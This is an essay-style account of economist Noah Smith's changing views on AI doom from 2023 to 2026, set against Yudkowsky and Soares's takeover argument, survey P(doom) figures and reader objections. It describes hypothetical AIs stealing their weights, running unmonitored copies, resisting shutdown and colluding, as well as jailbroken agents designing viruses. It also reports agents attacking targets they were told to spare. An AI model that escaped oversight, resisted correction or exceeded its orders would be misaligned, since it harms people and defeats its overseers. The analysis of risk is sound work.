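# Noah Smith's skepticism about AI doom, and how it changed from 2023 to 2026

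## Noah Smith and the argument that AI could end humanity

Noah Smith is an economist who writes Noahpinion, a newsletter about economics, technology and geopolitics. Since 2023 he has written several times about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity, a fear he first rejected and later partly accepted. By his own account in *So, what is Noahpinion anyway?*, he studied physics in college and economics at the University of Michigan, taught finance at Stony Brook University, and left a column at Bloomberg Opinion in late 2021 to write the newsletter full time. In Noahpinion (2025) he counted 414,000 readers, up from 280,000 a year earlier. He does not work in AI, as he points out in *My thoughts on AI safety* (2025). He describes himself as a techno-optimist and dislikes predictions of disaster in general. He subtitled *Don't be a doomer* "Flamboyant pessimism serves no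 useful purpose", and in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023) he complained that exaggerated risks draw attention away from real ones. But he grew up reading Vernor Vinge, Charles Stross, Arthur C. Clarke and Iain M. Banks, and in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, from early 2026, he writes that he always expected people to give way to something posthuman, whether godlike AIs, a hive mind or modified humans.

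### The argument of Yudkowsky and Soares

In late 2025, Smith set out to answer the thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about advanced AI for years, and Soares is its president. They think that a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task, would kill everyone if anyone built one with methods resembling today's. They do not think any existing system could do this.

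The argument's first premise is that AI can far exceed human ability. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident this will happen but decline to say when. Kraus (2025) gives their reasons in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book. Some companies are openly trying to build such a system and expect to profit from it. No law of physics limits the highest intelligence to brains. And AI that does AI research could speed up its own improvement in a feedback loop called an intelligence explosion. According to Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, another review of the book, this is the premise people outside the industry most often doubt, usually because superintelligence seems too far off to worry about. Many people in the industry accept it.

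To make a large language model, a system that learns from text to produce text, engineers run a fairly simple optimization procedure over trillions of words. The procedure adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the output is good. Engineers can test the finished system, but nobody can tell from the weights what it will do in a new situation. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted", because engineers do not write their behaviour line by line. They also expect these systems to have goals, in the modest sense that the chess program Stockfish behaves as if it wanted to win, defending its pieces and laying traps because doing so leads to victory. They think an AI trained to succeed at long tasks should acquire similar drives, which may match what the engineers intended only under the conditions of training. The book compares this to evolution, which favoured organisms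 that survive and reproduce but produced people who crave ice cream and Doritos.

Alignment is the work of making an AI's goals and conduct match what people intend, and its difficulty may be the most contested point in the argument. Kraus objects that AI development, unlike evolution, has engineers who can pause it, try out test cases and make changes. AI companies also have to sell useful products that comply with the law, and they might use today's AI to help align future systems. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI clever enough to solve the problem would already be too dangerous to trust. They add that testing systems too weak to kill anyone teaches engineers little about a system that could, much as testing a spacecraft on Earth teaches them little about how it will fare near Mars. Kraus finds no clear reason in the book to expect such a sharp divide between weak and dangerous systems.

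A superintelligence with a strange goal could be dangerous even to people who have nothing to do with that goal. The argument for this rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that certain intermediate aims help with almost any final one. *Instrumental convergence thesis*, a reference entry, lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact and acquiring resources. An AI that is switched off will not finish its task, so it has a reason to resist, whatever the task is. *Instrumental convergence*, a longer treatment, argues that even if we cannot tell whether an AI's goal is to fill the world with paperclips or with diamonds, we can still guess that it will seek more matter, energy and computing power. People need matter and energy too. MIRI's *The problem* (2025) concludes that most goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for us, and adds that our ignorance of the details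 does not make a good outcome as likely as a bad one.

This step is appealing partly because it does not require malice or consciousness. It does require the AI to pursue its goal without limit across the whole world, and a critic can doubt that training produces such goals. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) had already set out a more careful version of the worry in six premises, and the incentive to seek power over humans is one of its central ideas.

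Finally, for AI to end humanity, people would have to lose a fight against it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this fight to a cavalry regiment of 1825 meeting a modern army. Chips switch far faster than neurons fire, so a machine might think thousands of times faster than a person. It could also copy itself in minutes and might find weapons in unexplored parts of science. They spend three chapters on a story in which an AI named Sable steals its own weights, runs an unmonitored copy, gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. It then improves itself into a superintelligence and builds microscopic factories that copy themselves.

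The reviewer at Understanding AI considers this the weakest part of the case, and argues from the book's own account of training. If some systems are too complex for anyone to predict, however clever, then living cells, wars and elections are surely among them. A superintelligence would therefore have to run experiments like everyone else, and experiments are slow. It would also start with few resources. Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War, but power stayed with Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman, who controlled the resources needed to put the scientists' ideas to use. And if rival companies have systems nearly as good, a rogue AI would face all of humanity advised by the second-best AI.

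Yudkowsky and Soares answer this last point by saying that people would not know how to steer the other AIs either, and that the AIs might collude. Their reply depends on their claim about training. If companies can align most of their systems tolerably well, people have powerful allies and the cavalry comparison fails.

Much of the disagreement is about how quickly AI improves. If one system leaps far ahead of everything before it, there will be no comparable rivals to consult, and lessons from weaker models may not apply. If ability rises in smaller steps, people get warnings and time to react. Kraus notes that hardly anyone reacts in the story of Sable. Its makers do no real safety testing, and nobody suspects an AI of causing the plague. He finds that implausible in a world where AI is already so advanced.

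### Takeover, misuse and three outcomes

Everything so far concerns AI takeover, in which an AI acts on its own goals and seizes control from people. Misuse is a different danger, in which a person uses AI to do harm and the AI may be perfectly obedient. For example, a terrorist might ask an obedient AI to help make the same virus that Sable uses to start a pandemic for its own ends. The deaths would be the same, but the AI would need no hidden goals, resistance to being switched off, or superintelligence, only enough knowledge of biology. Most of the objections to Yudkowsky and Soares therefore don't apply to misuse.

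The difference between the two dangers also matters for alignment, which people use to mean either that an AI does what its user asks or that it has good values, which would include refusing some requests. Perfect obedience would do much to prevent a takeover, but it would do nothing to stop a murderer and might well help one.

There are also three outcomes to distinguish. Extinction means that everyone dies. In a civilizational collapse, survivors lose organized society and perhaps the means to rebuild it soon. Disempowerment means that people live on, perhaps quite comfortably, but no longer run the world. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, Smith makes a similar distinction between AI that kills us and AI that leaves us "comfortably impotent", and he feels very differently about the two. A takeover could end in extinction or disempowerment, depending on whether the AI has any use or regard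 for people. An engineered plague could cause a collapse without causing extinction, since it might not reach some islands.

### P(doom) and what researchers answered

People who debate AI risk often state their P(doom), the probability they assign to an AI-caused catastrophe. These estimates vary widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites the AI researchers Roman Yampolskiy, at 99%, and Yann LeCun, at effectively zero.

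Such a number means little unless the person giving it names the outcome and the conditions. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at upward of 90%, assuming governments don't respond aggressively in the near term. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has given a 25% chance that things go "really really badly". That phrase could cover any of the three outcomes above and perhaps some milder ones, so his figure can't be compared directly with MIRI's.

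Estimates vary partly because the takeover argument has four steps, and all of them have to hold. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, ends up at about 41%. At 50% for each, the result is about 6%. Two people who differ modestly at every step can therefore reach estimates so far apart that each thinks the other reckless or hysterical.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey from autumn 2023 that serves as an early benchmark. The 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those contacted, had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues. Each received one of three similar questions at random. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause or the period they named.

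| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Neither figure represents the whole field, and serious worry was more common than the median suggests. Between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave a probability of 10% or more. Even so, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones when asked separately about the long-run effects of machines that outperform human workers at every task.

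Two of the medians in the table are inconsistent, which is a reason for caution in relying on it. Extinction through loss of control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall, yet its median is twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so the difference could be partly due to chance, but the wording probably contributed. Grace and colleagues warn about this effect, citing an experiment by other researchers in which college graduates gave estimates of AI risk almost six orders of magnitude apart, depending on how the question was worded.

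The broader wording also combines takeover with misuse, and extinction with disempowerment, but excludes a collapse from which people recover. Elsewhere in the survey, 73% of respondents said that dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern. Grace and colleagues point out, however, that a scenario may rank high in concern because it seems likely or because it would be so terrible.

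Some of the other answers address individual steps of the takeover argument. The median respondent thought the case for an intelligence explosion was about as likely as not to be broadly correct, but gave only a 10% chance to the sudden leap that would most help Yudkowsky and Soares, in which AI becomes vastly better than humans within two years of matching them. Taking actions to attain power was the only one of eleven traits that leading AI systems might have by 2043 that the median respondent rated below an even chance. The respondents were closer to the book on alignment, which 57% called harder than other problems in AI.

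These experts know the technology, but they have no special training in forecasting, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. Their forecasts of the speed of progress have also shifted a good deal in a short time. Grace and colleagues report that the combined forecast in the 2022 survey gave an even chance that machines could outdo human workers at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, the date was 2047.

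A newer survey, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), reports a much higher figure among people who attended a discussion of the subject at Harvard University. Before the discussion, they answered a question adapted from the first one in the table. The median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, and the mean was 50.5%. Two years of rapid progress may explain part of the gap, and the organizers had also altered the question and offered ranges instead of a free answer. But people who attend a discussion of AI and extinction are likely to be worried about it already, so the result cannot show that AI researchers have moved from 5% to 50%.

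## 2023 to 2025: why Smith was not afraid

In early March 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Smith published *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* on Noahpinion. Some people in the technology industry were warning that AI would soon end humanity, and he thought chatbots had convinced many others of this. He argued that LLMs are not general intelligence and that nothing they can do leads to human extinction.

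### Only talk

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. Smith took it to mean a machine that can do everything people can do, only better, and that can control whatever computers control. He thought LLMs looked like AGI because people judge them the way they judge each other. When a stranger talks sensibly, people assume the stranger can also tell fact from fiction and learn some physics, because those abilities usually come together in humans. An LLM might talk sensibly without having the other abilities. Smith compared this to the gag in which someone pokes a fake hand out of a sleeve and everyone assumes there is an arm. He wrote that LLMs couldn't do physics, play Go or make art, and that engineers had to use a different model for each.

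LLMs also did nothing until someone typed something. Smith thought people act spontaneously because they constantly take in sights, sounds and their own thoughts, whereas an LLM received only a narrow kind of input, and only when people provided it. A company could run one all day at great expense, but he expected it would just produce more text. He therefore rejected a scenario, partly Yudkowsky's, in which AIs steal millions from a bank, pose as a university, trick a laboratory into making a deadly bacterium and pay someone to release it. An LLM couldn't operate a bank's systems or disguise its internet address unless engineers built and trained it to do so.

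Smith allowed that AGI "might indeed kill us all" if anyone ever built it, and that an autonomous AI with many abilities might do so without being AGI. His reassurance covered only LLMs. But he also made the much bolder claim that LLMs might not have brought AGI any closer than it was five or ten years earlier. The limits of LLMs in March 2023 were good evidence about the danger at the time, but not about what engineers would add to them by 2026.

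### Six ways for humanity to die

Smith listed six ways the human race could die out fairly quickly: nuclear war, bioweapons, other means of mass destruction such as an asteroid strike, mass suicide, extermination by robots, and environmental catastrophe. He then asked how an LLM could cause any of them.

Smith supposed that an LLM could start a nuclear war only if an officer with the launch codes asked a chatbot whether to fire and then did what it said. He granted that people can be that stupid, but thought a stupid person was far more likely to launch the missiles without asking. He expected that a government that put AI in charge of its nuclear weapons would almost certainly use a system that worked with numbers, not text. He thought that risk was worth worrying about, but that LLMs did not increase it.

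A commenter on Noahpinion (2023) described a route that Smith had left out. Hackers probably can't fire a missile, because human operators and computers cut off from the internet would stop them. But they might be able to fake an attack and provoke a real one in response. The commenter cited Operation Orchard, in which Israel hid a raid by feeding false information to Syria's air defences. Nobody has faked a nuclear strike this way, and no chatbot of 2023 could have. The route requires an AI that is good at hacking, but nobody would have to give it the launch codes.

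Smith gave a similar answer about robots. He wrote that robots do not act by reading text, so an LLM can tell a person what to do but cannot tell a robot. This was already doubtful at the time, and another reader replied with an example of a direct descendant of an LLM that could operate a robot and follow directions.

Given what Smith came to fear later, the most important part of the post was his answer about bioweapons and other weapons of mass destruction. He wrote that an LLM could "probably" teach terrorists or a rogue state to make them. But chatbots often made things up, he argued, so terrorists who trusted one might waste their money or blow themselves up. And if a chatbot did give the right method, the method must have come from a website, book or paper, where a determined person could have found it anyway. He therefore saw an LLM as a kind of search engine, and terrorists already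 had good ones. Even if an LLM let them find answers twice as fast, he didn't think this would affect the risk of extinction.

This argument assumes too much about what the determined person can do alone. A search engine returns documents, but the reader still has to know which ones matter, fill in what they leave out and work out why an experiment failed. A good tutor helps with all of that, so the danger depends both on how fast people can look things up and on how many of them can finish the job.

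Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would like to kill everyone, that one in 100,000 has the skill to try, and that the two traits are unrelated. Among 8 billion people, the expected number with both is 0.08, so probably nobody has both. If a tutor raises the skilled share to one in 1,000, the expected number rises to eight. Finding papers twice as fast would not have that effect, so Smith was right about the tool he described. He was probably also right about the chatbots of early 2023, which were unreliable tutors. But his comparison with search engines holds only as long as LLMs can't supply the skill.

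He was also asking only about extinction. One reader who agreed with him went further and said that people couldn't wipe out humanity even if they tried. That may be true, but a plague that killed a billion people would still be a catastrophe.

The remaining possibility was that LLMs would talk people into destroying themselves through war, terrorism, mass suicide or environmental ruin. Smith called this technically possible, though LLMs would have to act on their own in a way they could not. But he argued that cults, drugs, despots, online trolls and depression already lead people to do terrible things. If our safeguards on deadly weapons can't withstand that, he said, we will kill ourselves sooner or later with or without LLMs, so we should fix the safeguards instead of slowing down AI.

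The advice is sensible, but "sooner or later" covers very different levels of risk. A safeguard with a 0.1% chance of failing each year has about a 10% chance of failing within a century. At 1% a year, the chance is about 63%. Both safeguards will fail eventually, but anyone would much prefer the first, and a large supply of tireless persuaders could raise the yearly risk from 0.1% to 1%.

Smith's other, better reply was that a rogue LLM would have to make destroying humanity one of its first crimes. If it began by telling people to bet their savings on GameStop or cut off a leg, organizations would hear about it and be on their guard. This argument works well against a clumsy chatbot that turns nasty at random, but less well against an AI that can wait before doing any harm.

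### Was he arguing with anyone?

The most common complaint in the comments was that Smith had attacked a straw man. One reader wrote that hardly anyone in AI safety thought LLMs were going to destroy the world, and that the models worried people because they were a milestone towards more powerful systems and might attract more investment. Another said LLMs had shown how fast the field was moving, how competition pushed companies to take risks and how hard it was to control an AI's behaviour. A third thought Smith was "kicking the can down the road", because people should prepare for AGI even if it is far off.

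The complaint is a fair criticism of the headline. Smith conceded in the post that Yudkowsky didn't fear the products then on sale, so proving them harmless could not refute him. It might still reassure someone who had tried ChatGPT and panicked, as Smith said he hoped to do. On the larger question, Smith got some support from a reader who compared the fear of AGI to refusing to open the blinds in case a sniper is waiting outside, and asked the worriers to explain how existing systems would lead to a dangerous one.

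Smith and the safety researchers disagreed mainly over his remark that LLMs might not be progress toward AGI at all. If he was right, their milestone was an illusion. But his evidence was the list of things LLMs couldn't yet do, and such lists can go out of date quickly. MIRI gives the example of Go, where AI went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. This shows that what an AI fails at today can be a poor guide to what it will fail at next year, although Go is a narrow game with clear rules, so it doesn't prove that general ability will grow as fast.

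The most damaging objection was technical. A reader asked how the post would change if Smith considered Toolformer, a language model that researchers had described the month before. Toolformer learned to use outside tools, such as a calculator or a search engine, by writing requests to them into its text. The reader asked Smith to imagine that some of the tools could write and run code. If a program carries out whatever a model writes, the model can act by talking, so "all they do is talk" is no longer much of a limit. An LLM can command a robot in the same way. By 2026 Smith agreed that he had missed the importance of code.

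Smith had doubted that an LLM left running would do anything useful. A reader who liked this argument replied that an AI that works alone is worth more than one that needs supervision. Financial firms had already let trading algorithms act too fast for people to supervise, with occasional disasters such as the Flash Crash. The same reader thought human oversight might still hold back the spread of AI for decades. On this view, the limits Smith described were partly engineers' choices, and companies had a good reason to choose differently.

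### "Never do anything for the first time"

By December 2025 Smith was writing about superintelligence itself. A conversation with safety researchers at a Christmas party prompted *My thoughts on AI safety*. In it he admits that he knows of no law of the universe that would stop a superintelligence from killing everyone. Whether one would do so seemed unknowable to him at first, and he compares the question to ants five million years ago wondering what humans would do to their anthills in 2025.

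Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build such a thing. This reminds Smith of a line by the science fiction writer Gregory Benford, "Never do anything for the first time." Smith says one can imagine a catastrophe from almost any technology. Synthetic biology might kill us, social media might wreck our societies, and video games might absorb us so completely that we stop having children. Literacy and lower child mortality may already have set humanity on a slow decline by lowering birth rates. He argues that if our ancestors had feared agriculture this way, we would still be hunter-gatherers. He would rather see how far technology can take us than "stagnate and remain mere animals".

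This is a good reply to anyone who wants to ban whatever might conceivably kill us, but Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence probably would kill us, which they would not say about farming or video games. A ban on superintelligence would also leave most other technology alone, including most AI. In the Empiricrafting podcast *Noah Smith on Blogging, AI Economics, and Elite Overproduction*, Smith hopes that even modest AI will give humanity a chance of escaping stagnation. If modest AI is enough for that, stagnation is a weaker argument for building superintelligence.

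Smith has a point about the drawbacks of banning superintelligence. To be sure that nobody builds one, he says, a government would have to arrest anyone who tried to make something even remotely like it, as the Turing Cops do in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*. A ban would not guarantee a good future either, because if humanity is dwindling anyway, we might give up the one invention that could have helped.

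Suppose a future in which superintelligence goes well is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0. If a permanent ban would lose a share *s* of the good future, and building superintelligence has a chance *p* of killing everyone, then a ban is worth 1 − *s* and building is worth 1 − *p*. The ban is better whenever *p* is greater than *s*. Smith put extinction at about 0.1% that month, so by his estimate building is better even if a ban would lose only a hundredth of the good future. By MIRI's estimate of 90% or more, almost any ban is better than building. Comparisons with agriculture can't settle which estimate is right. Smith needs a reason to think that *p* is small, and his main one is that a superintelligence would prefer to live in peace.

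### Would a superintelligence choose peace?

Smith explained his optimism to paying subscribers in the rest of the December post, under the heading "Stoner kids, Singapore, and French forests". About two months later, he restated the argument for peace publicly in the Noahpinion post *Updated thoughts on AI risk*. He writes there that an AI could not safely do without people until it could run everything that keeps it going, from mines and chip factories to data centres and robots. By then, he expects it to understand that peaceful coexistence is "a better long-term bet than genocide". Smarter people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful, and he "sort of" expects the same of smarter AI.

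The first argument is that peace is more advantageous than conflict, so a clever AI will choose it whatever its goals are. The second is that intelligence and wealth have tended to make people gentler, so they may make AI gentler too.

The first question is whether an AI would gain more from peace than from seizing control. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Joe Carlsmith pointed out that an agent can often get the world closer to what it wants by controlling everything than by remaining a tool for someone else. He thought the calculation was much more complicated if power is spread among many actors and people have had some success in shaping the AI's values. The AI would then have to weigh what it could gain by seizing control against its chance of succeeding.

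Suppose an AI values total control at 100, life alongside people at 60 and a failed takeover at 0. It should attempt a takeover only if it thinks its chance of success is above 60%. This fits Smith's picture of a sensible machine that prefers a good deal to a risky war. But the chance of success rises as the AI gets smarter, and at 90% the same machine should attack. Greater intelligence would bring peace only if it also made living with people more valuable to the AI, or if rivals kept its chance of success low. Smith expects many superintelligences, "multiple gods" as he later put it. They might restrain each other, though Yudkowsky and Soares warn that they could collude.

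An economist's obvious answer to what people could offer an AI is comparative advantage. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything, because the better one saves its time for what it does best. But this shows only that trade is better than no trade, and it assumes that each side keeps its own property. If an AI could take our land and energy with little effort, it might gain more by using them itself than by buying what we make with them.

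Smith's own examples count against his historical argument. He likens an AI that no longer needs people to the European settlers who destroyed Native American civilization, and the settlers had the more advanced technology. Rich societies today may rarely fight each other, but they are near equals who can hurt each other. The better comparison is with how the powerful treat those who can't fight back. For example, humans are far cleverer than chickens and kill billions of them.

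In March 2026 he offered a more careful version of the argument. Early industrial societies cut down forests and poisoned rivers, but later environmental movements emerged, and people began to replant the forests and worry about coral. The great wars of the early twentieth century killed tens of millions of people, and he thinks such wars have become much less likely. On this account, new power brings growing pains, and then things settle down. That is some evidence that the strong can learn restraint toward the weak. But if a superintelligence had growing pains of its own, it might harm us before it learned restraint, as industrial societies harmed the forests.

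People may have become gentler for reasons that don't apply to an AI. Humans evolved in groups, and most of us feel some pity, want others to think well of us and fear death. Wealth and education may have acted on those motives by leading us to care about more people or by giving us more to lose. An AI might have none of these motives, only the "alien drives" that Soares discusses in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). Making such a system smarter might make it better at achieving its goals without making it any gentler, just as improving a chess program only makes it better at winning.

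This reply weakens Smith's analogy a good deal, though it doesn't show that AI will be hostile. LLMs learn from human writing, and companies then train them further to behave well, so they may pick up something like human motives without having evolved them. If so, Smith could be right that AI will be peaceful, but he would have to attribute this to its training rather than to a sufficiently intelligent AI working it out for itself.

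### Shapira's question

Liron Shapira, a tech entrepreneur who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and puts his own P(doom) at about 50%, debated Smith for nearly two hours in December 2025. When Smith came back to the show in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, Shapira recalled that one of their main disagreements was whether an AI that nobody programmed to be good would change itself to be good, or at least harmless.

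Whether an AI would choose to change its own goals is a hard question for Smith. Suppose an AI's goal is to make as many computer chips as possible, and it considers rewriting itself to care about people. It would judge the change by its current goal. A version that cared about people would leave room for farms and houses and so make fewer chips, which gives the AI a reason to refuse. The chapter list for the debate in Play Podcasts' *Doom Debates!* includes "Importance of Reflective Stability". A mind is reflectively stable if it would keep its goals even when free to rewrite them, so thinking harder won't improve the goals of a stable mind that starts with bad ones.

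Smith can avoid some of this, because an AI can be harmless without being good. It could leave us alone without changing its goals if fighting us wasn't worth the risk. Shapira's question wouldn't weaken his argument in that case, but we would be safe only as long as the odds in the calculation above still made fighting a bad choice for the AI.

Another item on the chapter list is orthogonality, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. It implies only that a brilliant and murderous AI is possible. Smith could still be right about what smart minds tend to be like, because a tendency can have exceptions. To show that such an AI is likely, Shapira needs an account of which goals training actually produces, and Smith needs one to support his claim about tendencies.

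A superintelligence might also not be very ambitious. In 2023 Smith wrote that it might exterminate us or might "just want to smoke some weed and play Xbox", and that nobody could know the probabilities. One chapter of the debate is called "The 'Stoner AI' Theory". A lazy superintelligence would be safe if it didn't need much electricity. The chip-maker above would refuse to become lazy for the same reason it would refuse to become kind. But people are less consistent. They take drugs that change what they want, lose interest in their ambitions and sometimes grow out of their worst ideas. An AI trained on our writing might be as changeable as we are, and it could become cruel as easily as it could become lazy.

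## Early 2026: what changed his mind

On 13 February 2026, the day after his pet rabbit accidentally bit him, Smith published *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*. He wrote that a tiger making the same mistake would have killed him, which is why most people keep pets they can overpower. People had never needed to apply this rule to intelligence, he argued, because nothing on Earth was smarter than they were. He expected that to change within a couple of years, if it hadn't already, and concluded that "we'll all be sleeping next to a tiger" for the rest of our lives.

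Readers asked why he had become so pessimistic, and a few days later he answered on Noahpinion in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*. He said it was partly because his rabbit had been sick and he was grumpy. He had ended even the gloomy post by hoping that AI would save us from low birth rates and "fascist overlords". But he had also become much more afraid that AI would kill people, for reasons unrelated to his mood.

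### Code is a language

Smith still thinks he was right about the chatbots of early 2023. He says his mistake was to write "LLMs" when his argument covered only chatbots. A chatbot is one use of an LLM, and the same LLM can also write software, because code is a language too. Code may be easier to learn than English, since a computer can check whether a program works. In a footnote, he credits a training method that relies on such checks. The model attempts a problem, a program tests the answer, and training strengthens whatever led to the answers that passed. People don't have to mark each attempt, so the model can train on a great many attempts.

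By early 2026 this skill had led to agents, programs that keep applying AI until a task is complete, and to vibe-coding, in which people describe the software they want and AI writes it. Smith's tiger post mentions CNBC journalists who couldn't code but made a copy of the business app Monday. Some of his readers thought he had fallen for hype. One software engineer in the Noahpinion comments couldn't get agents to solve complex problems without being heavily involved. Another commenter kept about four complex tasks running at once and had to step in less often each year. The second engineer's experience is more useful for forecasting because it shows how AI has kept improving, which is also why Smith's 2023 list of things LLMs couldn't do went out of date.

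In his defence, Smith points out that Yudkowsky was imagining something similar in 2022. In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI orders proteins over the internet and gets an unsuspecting person to mix them into the first stage of a tiny self-replicating factory. Smith had also considered an AI that helps people make a deadly weapon. But Yudkowsky's AI sends the emails and bribes the helper on its own initiative, which Smith had said an LLM couldn't do.

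### Viruses, tractors and robots

Smith describes three ways AI could bring down civilization and ranks them largely by how hard it would be to kill people that way. He thinks hunting people down with robots would be "fairly hard", starving them somewhat easier, and infecting them with engineered viruses "not actually very hard".

In the virus scenario, a terrorist jailbreaks an AI that is nearly as good as the best. He has it write a simulation that designs 100 viruses, each ten times as contagious as Covid and fatal in 90% of cases. He then has it write a program that hacks into automated virology laboratories to make and release the viruses. Smith doesn't know whether this is possible, but he worries because laboratories are becoming more automated and AI models have outscored virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work.

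He also expects competition to remove the people who might notice, because laboratories that keep a person in charge of each step will fall behind if full automation makes research faster. He predicts this wherever data is plentiful, outputs can be verified and nothing physical slows the work down. Code meets all three conditions, but virology doesn't. A programmer loses only a few seconds when a program fails, whereas nobody can be certain from a simulation what a real virus would do. The answer Smith got from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was that AI does not yet replace experiments. A reader added that a virus has to copy itself to do any harm, and that a thousand things must go right for it to succeed. So the success of vibe-coding is weaker evidence about biology than Smith takes it to be.

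Only one of the 100 candidates has to work. If each had an independent 1% chance, at least one would work about 63% of the time. But the chances would not be independent, because the same simulation would have designed all the viruses and a flaw in it could ruin every one. GPT-5.2 rated a few "good enough" pathogens as a more realistic worry. It rated a catastrophe from one compromised laboratory as unlikely, though plausibly more likely than many other AI disasters because it had "fewer required miracles".

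Smith's second danger is that farm machinery will stop working. Almost every tractor, harvester and food-processing machine in rich countries runs on software, and he expects AI to write all of it before long. An AI could then send a malicious update or wipe the programs, and people would begin to starve within weeks. He is annoyed that he missed this in 2023, since it is the plot of E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops".

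The failure could be disastrous even if it were accidental. Smith fears that in ten years too few people will be able to repair the code. He cites an experiment by Anthropic in which software developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI scored 17% lower than the others on a quiz about what they had just done. The experiment shows that people learn less when AI does the work, but it didn't measure how quickly experienced programmers lose their skills or how long they would need to relearn them. One reader compared coding to arithmetic, which schools still teach despite calculators and people could soon relearn. But even that might take too long if the food ran out in a few weeks.

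He ranks this danger below viruses because many companies make AI. If one system sabotaged the tractors, farmers could probably use another to fix them. He admits that the AIs might collude, or that the saboteur might lock everyone else out.

Robots come last because AI still needs people to run the mines, chip factories and data centres it depends on. An AI that controlled all of these, Smith writes, would control its own reproduction, as humans have always controlled theirs. In early 2026, robotics was still rudimentary, and AI also lacked the long memory he thinks it would need to survive alone. That leaves people time to prepare, and he expects an AI that could survive without them to prefer peace anyway.

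He soon changed this order. In March he kept viruses first but put a robot army a distant second, and said there was "no other way" to kill humans besides these two. He dropped starvation without giving a reason. He may have been thinking of extinction, since hunger would be more likely to cause collapse than extinction.

### The genie comes before the god

Smith explained his new fear more fully when he returned to Shapira's podcast, in an episode that Play Podcasts dates to 17 March 2026. He said AI would go through three stages, "Chatbot, genie, God". A chatbot answers questions. A genie can do enormously powerful things and work unsupervised for a long time, but only to do what someone has asked. A god has stable aims of its own. Smith had been arguing about gods because Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had told him to think about them, but he now believed genies would come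 first. He said the economist Chad Jones had reached a similar view, that AI's worst effects could arrive before its best ones.

Smith had always expected agents to become capable, but he was surprised that they stayed obedient as they improved. He had imagined that a powerful agent would have more of a will of its own, so it would refuse some orders or misbehave early enough to alarm people. Instead he saw people tell Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up a company or build a website, and it "sort of never wavers". He now thought AI could remain a "dutiful slave" for a very long time.

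Smith thinks a godlike superintelligence would have little reason to kill us. If he is right, a genie is more dangerous than a god, because it does what its user tells it and a few people do want to kill everyone. In March, he gave the example of a teenage boy who is rejected by a girl and "listens to too much Nirvana". The boy's AI agents design the viruses and order them by mail from a laboratory, which agents may also run. In *Here's how we're all going to die* (August 2026), Smith calls the AI in a similar story "well-aligned", meaning that it does only what it is told.

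The teenager would first have to jailbreak the AI, because companies train their models to refuse such requests. The plot works only if he can undo that training or find a copy in which somebody else already has. Smith accepts this. He told Shapira that he would lower his estimate if someone showed him that agents were incredibly hard to jailbreak, or that a doomsday virus would always be very hard to engineer. People can investigate both questions now, which is an advantage over arguing about what a godlike AI would want.

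He also argued that an AI that often makes mistakes would still be dangerous enough, because driving a car down a street takes much more reliability than killing the world. Knocking over a power line may take less reliability than driving, but the argument is hard to reconcile with the reader's point about viruses. A plague that ends civilization is difficult to make, and an error-prone AI might never manage it.

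### Are disobedient agents good news?

Smith says that the tendency of agents to go off track lowers his P(doom), for two reasons. The first is that an AI that doesn't do exactly what it is told might fail to carry out a murderer's instructions. He compares it to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. The second is that misbehaviour gives AI companies and governments a warning while the damage is still small. He says officials did little about sales of explosive fertilizer until Timothy McVeigh blew up a building with it in 1995.

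Petrov disobeyed for a good reason, so he is a poor model for most agents that go wrong. If an agent goes off track at random on one attempt in five, a terrorist who tries five times has a better than 99.9% chance that at least one attempt goes as ordered. Only an agent that reliably refused would stop him; random failures would hardly slow him down. An unreliable agent also endangers its well-meaning users. In the doom scenario Smith considers second most likely, an agent misreads an innocent instruction and makes a deadly virus by mistake, so he can't treat every lapse as reassuring.

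An incident later in 2026 shows the problem, because AI agents disobeyed their orders by doing more harm rather than less. *Regulate or die!* (Honigsbaum, 2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets they had instructions to leave alone, in an episode involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

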